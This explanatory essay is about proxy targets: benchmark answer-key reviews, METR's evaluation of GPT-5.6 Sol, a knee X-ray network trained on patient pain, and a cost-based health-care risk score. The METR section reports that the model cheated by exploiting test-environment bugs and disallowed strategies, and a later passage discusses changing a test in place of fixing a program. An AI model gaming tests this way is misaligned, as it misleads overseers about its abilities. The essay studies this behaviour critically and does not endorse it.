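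| | Items | Marked by the old key | In truth | After the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key right, model right | 700 | Right | Right | Right |
| Key right, model wrong | 200 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Key wrong, model right | 60 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Key wrong, model repeats its error | 30 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Key wrong, model makes another error | 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Model's score | 1,000 | 73% | 76% | 79% |

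The reviewers examine 270 items and correct the answer key for 70 of them. The model gains credit for 60 right answers that had been marked wrong, but it also keeps credit for 30 wrong answers that matched errors in the key, because nobody checked those items. Its score goes from three percentage points too low to three too high.

This kind of review can never lower the model's score, because a corrected answer adds a point if it matches the model's answer and otherwise changes nothing. A rise in the score therefore can't show that the review was fair.

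It can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a second model has exactly the same abilities, but its right and wrong answers on the bad items are unrelated to the first model's. The reviewers corrected 70 of those items because the first model disagreed with the key there. The second model would be right on about 42 of them. On the 30 bad items that remain, it would repeat the key's error about nine times and get credit for it. Its score would be

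(700 + 42 + 9) / 1,000 = 75.1%

The first model would then seem almost four points better than an equally good model. Reviewing every item where at least one model disagrees with the key would shrink this advantage but would still miss errors that all the models share.

The remedy is to check a random sample of the agreements as well. In the example, a sample of 100 of the 730 agreements would contain about four wrong keys. This suggests about 30 among all 730, so the estimated score would fall from 79 to 76 per cent. An estimate from 100 items would typically be off by a little over one point by chance, and a larger sample would be more accurate.

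Random sampling works only if the reviewers can recognise errors, which they probably couldn't always do with FrontierMath in 2024. It also needs reviewers who don't share the model's mistakes. A second model trained on much the same data may make the same mistakes, so a review done only by AI could approve them.

The audit of SWE-bench Verified came closest to checking only cases where the model and the benchmark disagreed, since it covered 138 tasks that o3 often failed. OpenAI responded by no longer reporting scores on the benchmark, rather than by raising them. The 82 flawed tasks it found are a good reason to do so, whatever the quality of the 362 tasks outside the audit. For SWE-bench Pro, the automated filter also looked at the models' attempts, but the deeper review covered only the 286 tasks it flagged. Reviewing a random sample of the other 445 would indicate how many faults the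 filter missed.

### When an unexpected success is cheating

A test can also mark a model's wrong answers as right, and how people treat those cases can matter a great deal. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to estimate the model's *50 per cent time horizon*, the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

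METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
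|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three rows cover the same model behaviour, labelled under different rules, and the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several informative long tasks, so the model's own behaviour determines which tasks count, much as a judge's decisions determine which defendants' outcomes appear in the records. Counting cheating as failure gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, which is too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would make the estimate too high.

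METR therefore looked at other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and at the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Based on these, it believes the model is not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, which is a reason not to take the 270-hour figure literally. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

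### Telling a valid answer from a way round the task

A model that answers PLD1 as written and a model that exploits a bug in a test both produce results the test's writers didn't expect. One difference is that the answer to PLD1 is right regardless of the key, and a mathematician can check it from the question alone. Similarly, a fix that makes a program draw the right diagrams under another function name would pass a new test that engineers wrote from the description, whereas a solution that relies on a bug in the old test would probably fail.

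Replacing the test doesn't catch every case. A model that has memorised the original fix to a program may write code that passes any reasonable test. The code is right and a user would be happy with it, but it is weak evidence that the model could fix a new fault. If the benchmark is meant to predict how well the model will do on other tasks, it also matters how the model got the answer, and fresh problems are a better check than a new test of the old one.

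Deciding which strategies a task disallows is also harder than it looks. OpenAI faulted programming tests for enforcing requirements that nobody had written down, and a developer could make the same complaint when METR penalises a model for going outside "expected" limits. METR thinks the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI asked whether someone could reasonably infer a missing requirement from the instructions and the surrounding code. That standard also works for cheating. No programmer could infer the name get_annotation from a request for better diagrams, but most would understand without being told that they should fix the program and not change the test.

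This makes a disputed success harder to judge than AlphaGo's move 37. The rules of Go define every legal move, so nobody could call the move cheating, even if professionals found it strange. People who set programming tasks leave some rules to common sense, and they may not discover which ones until a model breaks them. They can add those rules to the instructions for future tests. For past attempts, reviewers can compare the result with the original instructions before seeing its test score, so that a pass doesn't persuade them that the method was acceptable.

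## Knee X-rays: the patient's pain in place of the radiologist's grade

Only the patient feels the pain, so nobody else can check a pain score the way mathematicians can rework a problem to settle a disputed benchmark answer. In 2021 the computer scientist Emma Pierson and four colleagues, including Obermeyer and Mullainathan, trained a neural network on knee X-rays, using the patients' own pain scores as labels instead of a radiologist's grade of the damage. The network's scores accounted for much more of the difference in pain between Black patients and others than the radiologist's grade did. Pierson's team concluded that much of this pain comes from damage the grade misses. Another group later used the same collection of X-rays to show how easily a network can predict things that have nothing to do with the knee.

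### What the standard grade measures

In osteoarthritis, the cartilage in a joint wears away and the bone around it changes. Radiologists rate the disease's severity on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 (no sign of disease on the X-ray) to 4 (severe). They look for a narrowed gap between the bones, spurs of new bone, and hardened bone beneath the cartilage. A grade of 2 or more usually counts as osteoarthritis.

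The scale dates from 1957. Obermeyer's slides about the knee study, *Algorithms Can Fight Bias*, note that the original research was on coal miners in Lancashire and did not mention their race or sex. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* (Gillani, von Eisenhart‐Rothe and colleagues, 2026) calls the grade the gold standard for severity, but adds that it is insensitive to fine changes and depends on the radiologist's interpretation. X-rays also don't show cartilage, ligaments or the lining of the joint, where some of the disease occurs.

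The radiologist's grade is associated with patients' pain, but the two often don't match. Bedson and Croft (2008), in *The discordance between clinical and radiographic knee osteoarthritis*, collected surveys that recorded both knee pain and X-ray findings. Between 15 and 76 per cent of people with knee pain had osteoarthritis on their X-rays, and between 15 and 81 per cent of people with osteoarthritis on their X-rays had pain. The ranges are wide partly because the surveys defined pain and disease differently. *Radiographic Knee Osteoarthritis and Knee Pain*, a study of five racial and ethnic populations, found a strong association between grade and pain, even in knees with mild disease.

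### The pain gap and its two explanations

The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Pierson's team used data from 4,172 of the 4,796 participants, who had X-rays at the start and at up to four yearly follow-ups. This gave 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit.

Patients answered a questionnaire about how much each knee hurt during activities such as fully straightening it. Scores run from 0 (the worst pain) to 100 (no pain), and 86.1 or below counts as severe. Under this lenient cut-off, pain was severe in 38 per cent of all knees in the test data and in 58 per cent of Black patients' knees. Black patients' scores averaged 10.6 points lower than other patients', a large difference given the standard deviation of 16.2.

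Black patients' X-rays also looked worse, but not by enough to explain the gap in pain. Among patients with the same grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only about 9 per cent of the full gap.

One explanation for Black patients' greater pain is that they have more damage inside the knee than the grade records. The other is that something outside the knee, such as stress, isolation or poor access to treatment, makes the same damage more painful. A surgeon can treat the damage but can do very little about causes outside the knee. According to Obermeyer, earlier researchers typically compared patients with similar X-rays, found that Black patients still had more pain, and looked for reasons outside the knee. This reasoning works only if the grade captures all the damage that matters, and a doctor who follows it may ask a Black patient about depression without looking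 again at the joint.

### Training on the patient's report

A network that learned to reproduce the radiologists' grades would also have reproduced whatever the radiologists overlook, so the team used the patient's pain as the target instead. In the terms Guo and colleagues use, the team replaced the rule g, which turns recorded outcomes into a target, before any training began. Because the team had chosen pain, the network could only help to show whether an X-ray contains information about pain that the grade leaves out.

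The network was a standard 18-layer design that had already learned to recognise objects in ordinary photographs. It received an X-ray of both knees and predicted the pain in one of them. Training minimised

(pain − predicted pain)² + λ × the sum of (feature − predicted feature)²

where the features are 19 ratings by radiologists, including the grade itself, and λ sets how much they count. The radiologists' labels therefore still had a role, which was to steer the network towards medically meaningful shapes. Pain remained the main target, and the team chose between versions of the network by how well they predicted it. They trained on 2,877 patients and tested on the other 1,295, whom they had set aside before starting the analysis.

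| | Radiologist's grade | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in pain explained (R²) | 10% | 16% |
| Pain gap between Black and other patients accounted for | 9% | 43% |
| Pain gap by income accounted for | 16% | 32% |
| Pain gap by education accounted for | 8% | 30% |

To calculate the racial figures, the team fitted the regression

pain = a + b × B + c × S

where B is 1 for Black patients and 0 for others, and S is a measure of severity. The coefficient b is the gap that remains between patients of equal severity. It was 10.6 points with no measure of severity, 9.7 with the grade and 6.1 with the network's score. The fall from 10.6 to 6.1 is the 43 per cent, with a confidence interval of 33 to 56 per cent. More than half of the gap remained.

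It may seem odd that a score explaining only 16 per cent of the variation in pain can account for 43 per cent of the racial gap. The score is indeed a poor guide to how much any one knee hurts. But the racial gap is itself only a small part of the variation between patients. Black patients were 16 per cent of the test group, so the gap's share is roughly

0.16 × 0.84 × 10.6² / 16.2² ≈ 6%

and a weak predictor of individual pain can account for much of that. Unfortunately, so can a useless one. A "severity score" that recorded nothing but the patient's race would explain 6 per cent of the variation in pain and all of the racial gap. The 43 per cent therefore says little about knees until other evidence shows where the network's predictions come from.

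### From predictable pain to a cause in the knee

The team argues that stress and isolation don't appear on an X-ray, so if a network can predict pain from the image, the cause must be something in the image. Obermeyer puts it almost as simply in his slides. Jure Leskovec, another member of the team, said in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) that "the pain is in the knee" and that if it weren't, even AI would fail to capture it.

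This is too strong, because an X-ray contains information about more than the disease. It can reflect the patient's age, sex and weight, the machine and the clinic, and any of these may go with stress or poverty. A made-up case shows how the argument could fail. Two clinics each see 100 patients, and all 200 knees are identical. Patients at the first clinic live under more strain and rate their pain at 30 on average, on a scale where higher is worse. Patients at the second average 10. The first clinic has 80 Black patients and the second has 20, so

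- Black patients' average pain is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26
- other patients' average pain is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14

and the gap is 12 points. If the clinics' X-ray machines leave slightly different shades of grey, a network can learn to predict 30 for one shade and 10 for the other. Its score would account for the entire gap, even though the knees don't differ at all.

Pain could also change the X-ray image. Whatever made the knee hurt, the patient may walk less and lose bone, or stand differently for the X-ray. The argument requires that the image still predicts pain among patients who are alike in everything outside the knee, and that what the relevant part of the image shows causes the pain rather than results from it.

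### Refried beans, beer and the name of the clinic

Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and Frances Koback, of Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire, tested how much irrelevant information a network can extract from the same collection. In 2024 they trained networks, also with 18 layers, to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided refried beans or beer. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, where guessing would give 0.5. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* quotes the researchers as saying that the models are "not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer", though the results weren't due to chance either.

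The networks had found shortcuts, patterns that predict the target in one dataset but have nothing to do with the question. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on detecting shortcuts, gives two examples from other scans. Some networks detected a collapsed lung from the drain that doctors had already inserted to treat it, and in another dataset, which scanner was used predicted the hip fracture labels perfectly. A network that relies on such a pattern can score well in testing and then fail at a hospital with different scanners or practices.

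The knee collection had five recruitment sites, so the clinic is an obvious source of shortcuts. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, trained a network that identified the clinic from the X-ray with over 95 per cent accuracy. They also found that patients and their outcomes differed considerably between clinics, so knowing the clinic would help to predict an outcome. Health Imaging reports that, in the experiment on beans and beer, networks could also predict the year an X-ray was taken.

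Some of this information comes from real anatomy rather than the machine. If men drink more beer and have larger bones, a network can use bone size to predict beer drinking. It would be right fairly often, even though beer drinking is not a property of the knee. A network trained to predict pain could use weight or sex in the same way, and testing it at another hospital might not reveal this, because the same relationship could hold there.

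Shortcuts are also hard to remove. In Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, Hill explains that a network prevented from learning one shortcut will learn another it had ignored. He thinks the burden of proof "just goes way up" when researchers use these models to discover new patterns in medicine. But he and his colleagues warn that a network's ability to learn a shortcut doesn't prove it uses that shortcut when trained for another task. Their experiment shows that Pierson's network could have predicted pain without any information about damage. The evidence on whether it did so comes from the checks that Pierson's team ran three years earlier.

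### What the original checks rule out

Most of these checks test whether the score still predicts pain when other facts are held constant, as measured by the coefficient on the score. A coefficient of 1 means that when a knee's predicted pain is ten points worse, its actual pain is also ten points worse on average. The coefficient was 0.94 with no other facts in the regression.

| Possible source of the prediction | Check | Result |
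|---|---|---|
| Race, income or education | Hold all three constant | Coefficient falls to 0.83 |
| Clinic, visit, age, sex, marital status, body mass, past injury or surgery, smoking and drinking | Hold all of them constant | Coefficient falls to 0.77 |
| Body mass alone | Compare patients within four weight bands | Score explains more variation than the grade in every band |
| Recognising the clinic | Train on four sites and test on the fifth, for each site in turn | R² averages 0.13, against 0.10 for the grade |
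| Features radiologists already rate | Hold all 19 constant | Coefficient stays about the same, at 0.95 |
| Finer steps than a five-point grade | Sort the score into five groups of the same sizes as the grades | R² is 0.15, against 0.10 for the grade |

The test on the fifth site is the best answer to the result of Koback and colleagues, because it shows that recognising the clinic can't have been the network's main method. A network that has never seen a clinic's X-rays can't have learned how much pain that clinic's patients report. The network trained on all five sites had an average R² of 0.14 when calculated site by site, so leaving a site out lowered performance very little. The scores from these tests also accounted for an average of 31 per cent of the racial gap, compared with 7 per cent for the grade.

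Gillani and colleagues would not count this as independent testing, because the sites shared the same protocols and quality control. Testing on the fifth site would not reveal a quirk common to all five, such as staff positioning heavier patients differently from lighter ones. The comparison within weight bands makes that example less worrying, though a band still contains people of different weights.

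Together, the recorded facts about the patient and the visit explain about a fifth of the relationship between score and pain, since accounting for them lowers the coefficient from 0.94 to 0.77. This suggests that the network picked up some information of the kind that predicted beer drinking, but not that it picked up only that. However, these facts don't include stress, depression or social isolation, the main outside causes the study set out to test. Income, education and marital status are only rough stand-ins for them.

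The team also covered parts of the X-ray and recorded how much the prediction changed. In the example they published, the most influential regions were in and around the gap between the bones, where a doctor would look, rather than in a corner where a clinic might put its marker. This is only mildly reassuring, because *Mask of Truth*, a study of networks that read medical images, warns that a model can use the wrong feature within the correct region. Covering the same part of the X-ray would change the prediction whether the model used the size of the bones or damage to them.

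### Whether the network recognised race

The checks on race show that the score also predicts pain among patients of the same race, so it isn't merely a guess at the patient's race. But they don't show how much of the 43 per cent comes from recognising race.

The regression explains why. Adding a severity score to it reduces the racial gap by

c × (the difference in average score between the two groups)

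A hypothetical network measures real damage, which is one point worse on average among Black patients. It also recognises race from the image and adds four points to each Black patient's predicted pain, because Black patients in its training data reported more pain. The ranking of knees within each group stays the same, so the score predicts pain within each group as well as before, c does not change, and the network would pass the check of holding race constant. Yet if c is 1, the score now accounts for five points of the gap, four of which come from race.

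*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes how networks identified patients' race from chest X-rays and other scans, which doctors had not known was possible.

To test whether the variety of the training data mattered, Pierson's team retrained the network without any Black patients. That network could not learn that Black patients report more pain, yet its score still accounted for about 20 per cent of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Body mass or signs of poverty may have contributed to this result, but race itself could not have done so directly. The 20 per cent is therefore much harder to dismiss than the 43 per cent.

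Networks trained on equally large datasets that included Black patients accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. The team attributes the improvement to learning from a more diverse group. They may be right, since some kinds of painful damage could be rare among white patients. But with Black patients in the data, the networks could also have learned the link between race and pain. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing how well networks trained with and without Black patients rank Black patients by pain. Recognising a new kind of damage would improve that ranking, but adding the same number of points to every Black patient's score would not.

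### Comparing a person's two knees

Comparing a person's left and right knees avoids most of these problems. *Radiographic Knee Osteoarthritis and Knee Pain* lists reasons why two people with the same damage may report different pain, including genes, past experience, mood and culture, and researchers can't record them all. Mood, race and income are the same for both of a person's knees, which are also usually X-rayed at the same clinic, on the same machine and on the same date.

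Chang, Felson and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of knee pain from MR imaging using a convolutional Siamese network*, applied this idea to magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which shows soft tissue as well as bone. A Siamese network passes two images through identical copies of the same network and compares the results. Each pair of images showed the same person's painful and painless knees. The review *Emergence of Deep Learning in Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis* gives the AUC as 0.808. Most of the regions that influenced the network showed fluid and inflammation in the lining of the joint.

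Shortcuts based on the person or the clinic don't help with this task, so the result is strong evidence that a painful knee often looks different from a painless one. Inflammation is also a plausible cause of pain. But the study did not examine the racial gap. X-rays also don't show the joint's lining, so Pierson's network is unlikely to have detected inflammation there directly.

Pierson's team had MRI readings for 22 per cent of their observations. Among these, the radiologists' ratings of bone, cartilage and meniscus explained 14 per cent of the variation in pain, and the network's X-ray score explained 20 per cent. The ratings accounted for only 2 per cent of the racial gap, and the score for 52 per cent. The team thinks radiologists are missing damage on both kinds of scan. But an MRI shows more of the joint than an X-ray, so the experts' failure to find the damage there could also mean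 that the score comes partly from recognising race. Comparing left and right knees could help here too. The collection has a pain score for each knee, so researchers could check whether the knee the network rates as worse usually hurts more, and whether this holds equally for Black patients.

Later visits provide some evidence. Among patients with the same pain at the start, those whose score was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain later. Their X-rays also deteriorated slightly more, by 0.07 standard deviations of the grade. Radiologists' judgments of later damage don't depend on what the patient reports, so they are a useful check, but a weak one here because the network had also trained on the grade and may simply have detected early signs of a higher one.

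### Testing the idea at other hospitals

The best way to deal with shortcuts peculiar to one collection of X-rays is to use another collection. *Emory Knee Radiograph Dataset* (Price, Adleberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of 503,261 X-rays from 83,011 patients at four hospitals affiliated with Emory University in Atlanta. About 40 per cent of the patients are Black, compared with 16 or 17 per cent in the data Pierson's team used. On a scale from 0 to 10, average knee pain was 4.7 for Black patients and 3.6 for white patients, although the Black patients were about four years younger on average.

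In *Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction*, Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) used 33,138 of these images to predict pain recorded within a week of the X-ray. Their four methods were off by about two points on average, with similar errors across racial groups. They call the errors moderate and conclude that X-rays alone are not enough to assess pain. The results support the modest claim that networks can be trained on pain in ordinary hospital data. They don't replicate the main finding, because the study did not test whether the predictions account for more of the racial gap than the grade does.

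The Emory grades would complicate such a test because they come from another network. That network agreed with human graders on 75.9 per cent of knees in a different collection, but Price and colleagues did not check it systematically on their own collection. If its grades are noisier than a radiologist's, a new score would outperform them too easily. The pain records are also imprecise, because hospital staff recorded pain as a single number, often without making clear which part of the leg hurt.

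Models usually perform worse on new data. Gillani and colleagues reviewed 33 studies that used networks to predict how knee osteoarthritis would progress, 32 of which trained them on data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. The median AUC was 0.81 within the original data and 0.75 on outside data, which only nine studies had tested. They concluded in August 2026 that these models are not ready for clinical use.

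Few studies in the review used pain as the target. Of the 33, only two defined progression by symptoms alone, while 14 used changes on the scan and eight used surgery. Models that predicted surgery had the highest median AUC, 0.87, but Gillani and colleagues consider surgery a poor measure of disease because it also depends on insurance, access to care and race.

### Who would get a new knee

Surgeons can replace a badly damaged knee with an artificial joint. American guidelines require some evidence of damage on the X-ray but no particular grade. In practice, patients with higher grades are more likely to have the operation. In the study's data, Black patients' odds of having knee surgery were 0.78 times those of other patients, and their odds of taking opioids were 2.17 times those of other patients.

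Pierson's team simulated a rule under which a knee qualifies if it has severe pain and a grade of at least 3. They then replaced the grade with the network's score, divided into five levels with as many knees in each as in the corresponding grade, so the same number of knees counted as severely damaged. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11 to 22 per cent, and the share that had severe pain but did not qualify fell from 51 to 40 per cent. For patients with low incomes, the share that qualified rose only from 10 to 13 per cent.

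Part of this increase follows from how the rule works. A knee must hurt to qualify, and the new score was trained to predict which knees hurt, so it will tend to select more knees that meet the pain requirement. Black patients have more pain, so this effect is largest for them. It would occur even if the score partly reflected race or body mass, so the simulation can't show that the extra knees need surgery.

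The study did not follow anyone whose treatment depended on the score, and the team describes this part of the analysis as speculative. They also couldn't identify which features the network used. The 19 features that radiologists rate explain 73 per cent of the variation in the score, and the rest is unexplained. But in the later ECG study, researchers recovered at least one visible sign from their network. A surgeon who gets a high score for a knee that looks healthy on the X-ray therefore has a heatmap, but no description of what is wrong or what to repair.

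This matters more when a score is used to decide on surgery than in most other uses. Replacing the joint may relieve pain that comes from damage the grade misses, but if the score mainly reflects the patient's weight or circumstances, the patient may go through major surgery and still be in pain. The team notes that no trial had specifically shown that the benefit of a replacement depends on how the X-ray looks, so the old grade is not a proven guide either.

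Reported pain reflects what patients want relieved better than the grade does, but a surgeon's decision depends on how much an operation would reduce that pain. A trial could measure this directly in patients with severe pain, a low grade and a high score by randomly assigning them to surgery or the usual treatment and asking both groups about their pain a year later.

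## Health-care need measured by cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that hospitals were using to choose patients for extra care. It showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The model was good at predicting its target, the cost of a patient's care, but cost was a faulty measure of need.

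### Why hospitals predicted cost

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to choose patients. Health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

The model in the study gave each patient a yearly risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For those between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the primary care doctor received background information and decided whether to enrol them. The model used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict the total cost of each patient's care in the coming year.

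Cost seemed a fair proxy for need because sicker people receive more care on average, and insurers already record what they pay. Health has many dimensions, and no single measure captures it precisely. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that health systems could measure need directly through detailed assessments, but that practical barriers stop them. The programmes were also partly meant to save money, and the most expensive patients seemed to offer the largest savings.

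Using cost to measure need was the normal approach in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used models, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. But care management mainly prevents emergencies, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up, so it doesn't generally reduce total costs.

### Equal costs and unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The team had a commercial model's inputs, scores and target, which outside researchers rarely get to see. They could also link each score to the patient's medical records and bills.

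They asked whether patients with the same score had the same average outcome, whatever their race:

E[Y | score, Black] = E[Y | score, White]

If Y is cost, this was roughly true. If Y is the number of active chronic illnesses, it was not.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost that year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost that year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
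| Chronic illnesses, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Laboratory results and blood pressure readings agreed with the count of illnesses. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The true gap may be larger, because Black patients made fewer outpatient visits and doctors may have missed more of their illnesses.

Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. A made-up example shows what this does to a score. Suppose hospitals spend $2,000 a year per illness on White patients and $1,500 on Black patients. Then

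number of illnesses = cost / spending per illness

and of two patients who will each cost $6,000, the White patient has three illnesses and the Black patient has four. A perfect forecast of cost would give them the same score. More data or a better model can't solve this problem, because the forecast is already right.

Insured patients may still struggle to get care if they lack transport or can't take time off work. Relations with doctors matter too. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. Black patients also received different kinds of care than equally ill White patients, with fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency visits and dialysis.

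### How many more Black patients would qualify

Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those who qualified automatically. The researchers simulated removing the gap in health by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share to 46.5 per cent.

This figure, the paper's best-known result, comes from a simulation that used patients' actual illnesses that year, which no model knows in advance, and only ever replaced White patients with Black ones. It is therefore not a forecast of what a better model would do. When the researchers trained a model to predict chronic illness, 26.7 per cent of its highest-risk group was Black, which is a more realistic guide to the effect of changing the target.

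### Three targets compared

The team trained that model and two others in the same way on the same predictors, which excluded race. The other two predicted total cost and *avoidable cost*, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The team tested all three models on the one-third of the data kept out of training. The table shows how much of each outcome came from the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores.

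| Training target | Share of total cost | Share of avoidable cost | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on chronic conditions captured about 41 per cent more of them than the total-cost model did, which is not a trivial difference. Obermeyer and colleagues call the models' performance "notably similar", and that is fair in comparison with the racial make-up of the groups, which varied nearly twofold.

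Each model did best on its own target, as expected. Avoidable cost is a more neutral test of the two models that were not trained to predict it, and their scores were nearly equal, at 18.7 and 18.2 per cent. A hospital that judged these two by avoidable cost would have had little reason to prefer either, although one model's group contained almost twice as many Black patients as the other's.

Doctors decided whether to enrol patients with scores between the 55th and 97th percentiles, so they could have made up for errors in some of the scores, but they changed little. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that drew patients at random from those with the same scores. The enrolled patients accounted for 3.3 per cent of all active chronic conditions, and the randomly drawn patients for 3.4 per cent. Choosing the patients with the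 worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share of Black patients to 26.9 per cent and the share of conditions to 6.4 per cent.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that their method of learning from experts who agree could help here too, because health professionals may easily recognise some kinds of complex need, however much the patient's care has cost. The enrolment figures at this hospital give this idea little support. However, enrolment also depended on administrative matters, such as which clinic a patient attended, so the figures may understate what the doctors knew.

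### Who found the fault

People discovered the problem by comparing the scores with outcomes other than the target. The model's accuracy did not reveal it, and neither did a check for racial bias that used cost as the outcome. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) makes the general point that a model can meet fairness criteria and still predict the wrong quantity. It proposes a statistical test for this, based on psychologists' older requirement that a measure of one thing should not turn out to measure another.

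Machine learning did help once people had thought of other targets. By training a model on each, the researchers could show how much the choice of target affected who would get care. But they had to suggest chronic illness as a target themselves, and they preferred it because they knew what the programme was for.

The team finished its analysis before contacting the model's manufacturer, which then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same predictors and training method. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 per cent.

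This measure was likely to improve because the new target partly measured health. The size of the reduction is still evidence that a company could fix most of the disparity without redesigning its model. In 2019 the researchers were working unpaid with the manufacturer on a version they hoped it would release.

### When more information makes the choice worse

A flawed target also affects which predictors a model should use. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding predictors can make a model worse when its target is a proxy. Engineers often give a model all the data they have, assuming it will ignore whatever is useless.

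Two patients can be equally ill even though one spent much more on health care last year. Past spending helps a model predict next year's spending, partly because it reflects how easily each patient gets care. If past spending adds no information about need, a model that uses it will predict cost better but rank patients by need less accurately.

In mathematical terms, let Y be the need, Y′ the cost, X the information already in the model and Z the extra predictor. Assume that the best prediction of cost is a straight-line function of Z once X is fixed. Then leaving out Z gives a smaller squared error on Y if, among patients with the same X, Z is on average

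- associated with Y′, and
- unrelated to Y, or associated with it in the opposite direction.

Engineers can check the first condition in their own data. Checking the second usually requires assumptions about Y, because they have no record of Y.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer's team had released, which imitates the original records without exposing real patients. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 predictors, including past spending, age, sex and race. The other used only the 128 that described current health. For every number of available places they tested, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it also selected more Black patients.

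A search for overlooked predictors can therefore do harm if the target is wrong. The search might reveal a new and reliable predictor of cost, such as living near a specialist clinic, and the hospital would then give even more places to people who already get plenty of care.

### Letting software suggest a target

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests whether software can help choose the target, using AEquity, a measure based on how readily a model can learn from each group's data. Among patients whom a model rated as high-risk by total cost, AEquity differed clearly between Black and White patients, by 0.47. When the model used chronic conditions instead, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The result supports chronic conditions as the target, the same choice that Obermeyer and colleagues had favoured.

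This is encouraging, but researchers already knew that cost was a poor target and had supplied the alternatives. The measure also detects only differences between groups, not whether a target represents need. A target unrelated to need, such as whether a patient's birthday falls on an even date, would probably also show no difference between Black and White patients.

Other tools rank possible targets by how well a model predicts them. Guo and colleagues tested how such rankings affect people's choices. They recruited 48 science and technology students who had taken at least one course or tutorial in machine learning. The participants imagined working for a university during the Covid-19 pandemic. In one task they had to find students who needed therapy, and in the other, students who needed tutoring.

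Neither goal was in the data, so participants had to build a target from ten yes-or-no survey answers. For the therapy task these ranged from frequent worry about mental health to frequent hand-washing. Participants could use one answer or join two with "or", which gave 10 + 45 = 55 possible targets. For each target they tried, the software trained a model and reported its *sensitivity*, the share of positive cases that the model found. It also gave some participants a list of recommendations:

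- **Relevance first** ranked targets by how close their wording was to the goal, according to a language model, and showed that score.
- **Performance first** ranked them by sensitivity.
- **Both** put at the top the targets that no other target beat on one count without losing on the other, and showed both scores.

A fourth version gave no recommendations. Each participant used a different version for each of the two tasks, so 24 people used each version. The table compares their final choices in standard deviations.

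| Comparison | Sensitivity | Relevance by the software's score | Relevance by participants' judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list, compared with both | 0.84 higher | 1.16 lower | 0.75 lower |
| Performance first, compared with both | 1.13 higher | 1.34 lower | 0.84 lower |
| Performance first, compared with relevance first | 0.84 higher | 1.33 lower | 0.78 lower |

These are large effects. The last column is the fairer test because the software's score had guided some participants. The differences in that column are smaller, and the one for people with no list could be due to chance (p = 0.066).

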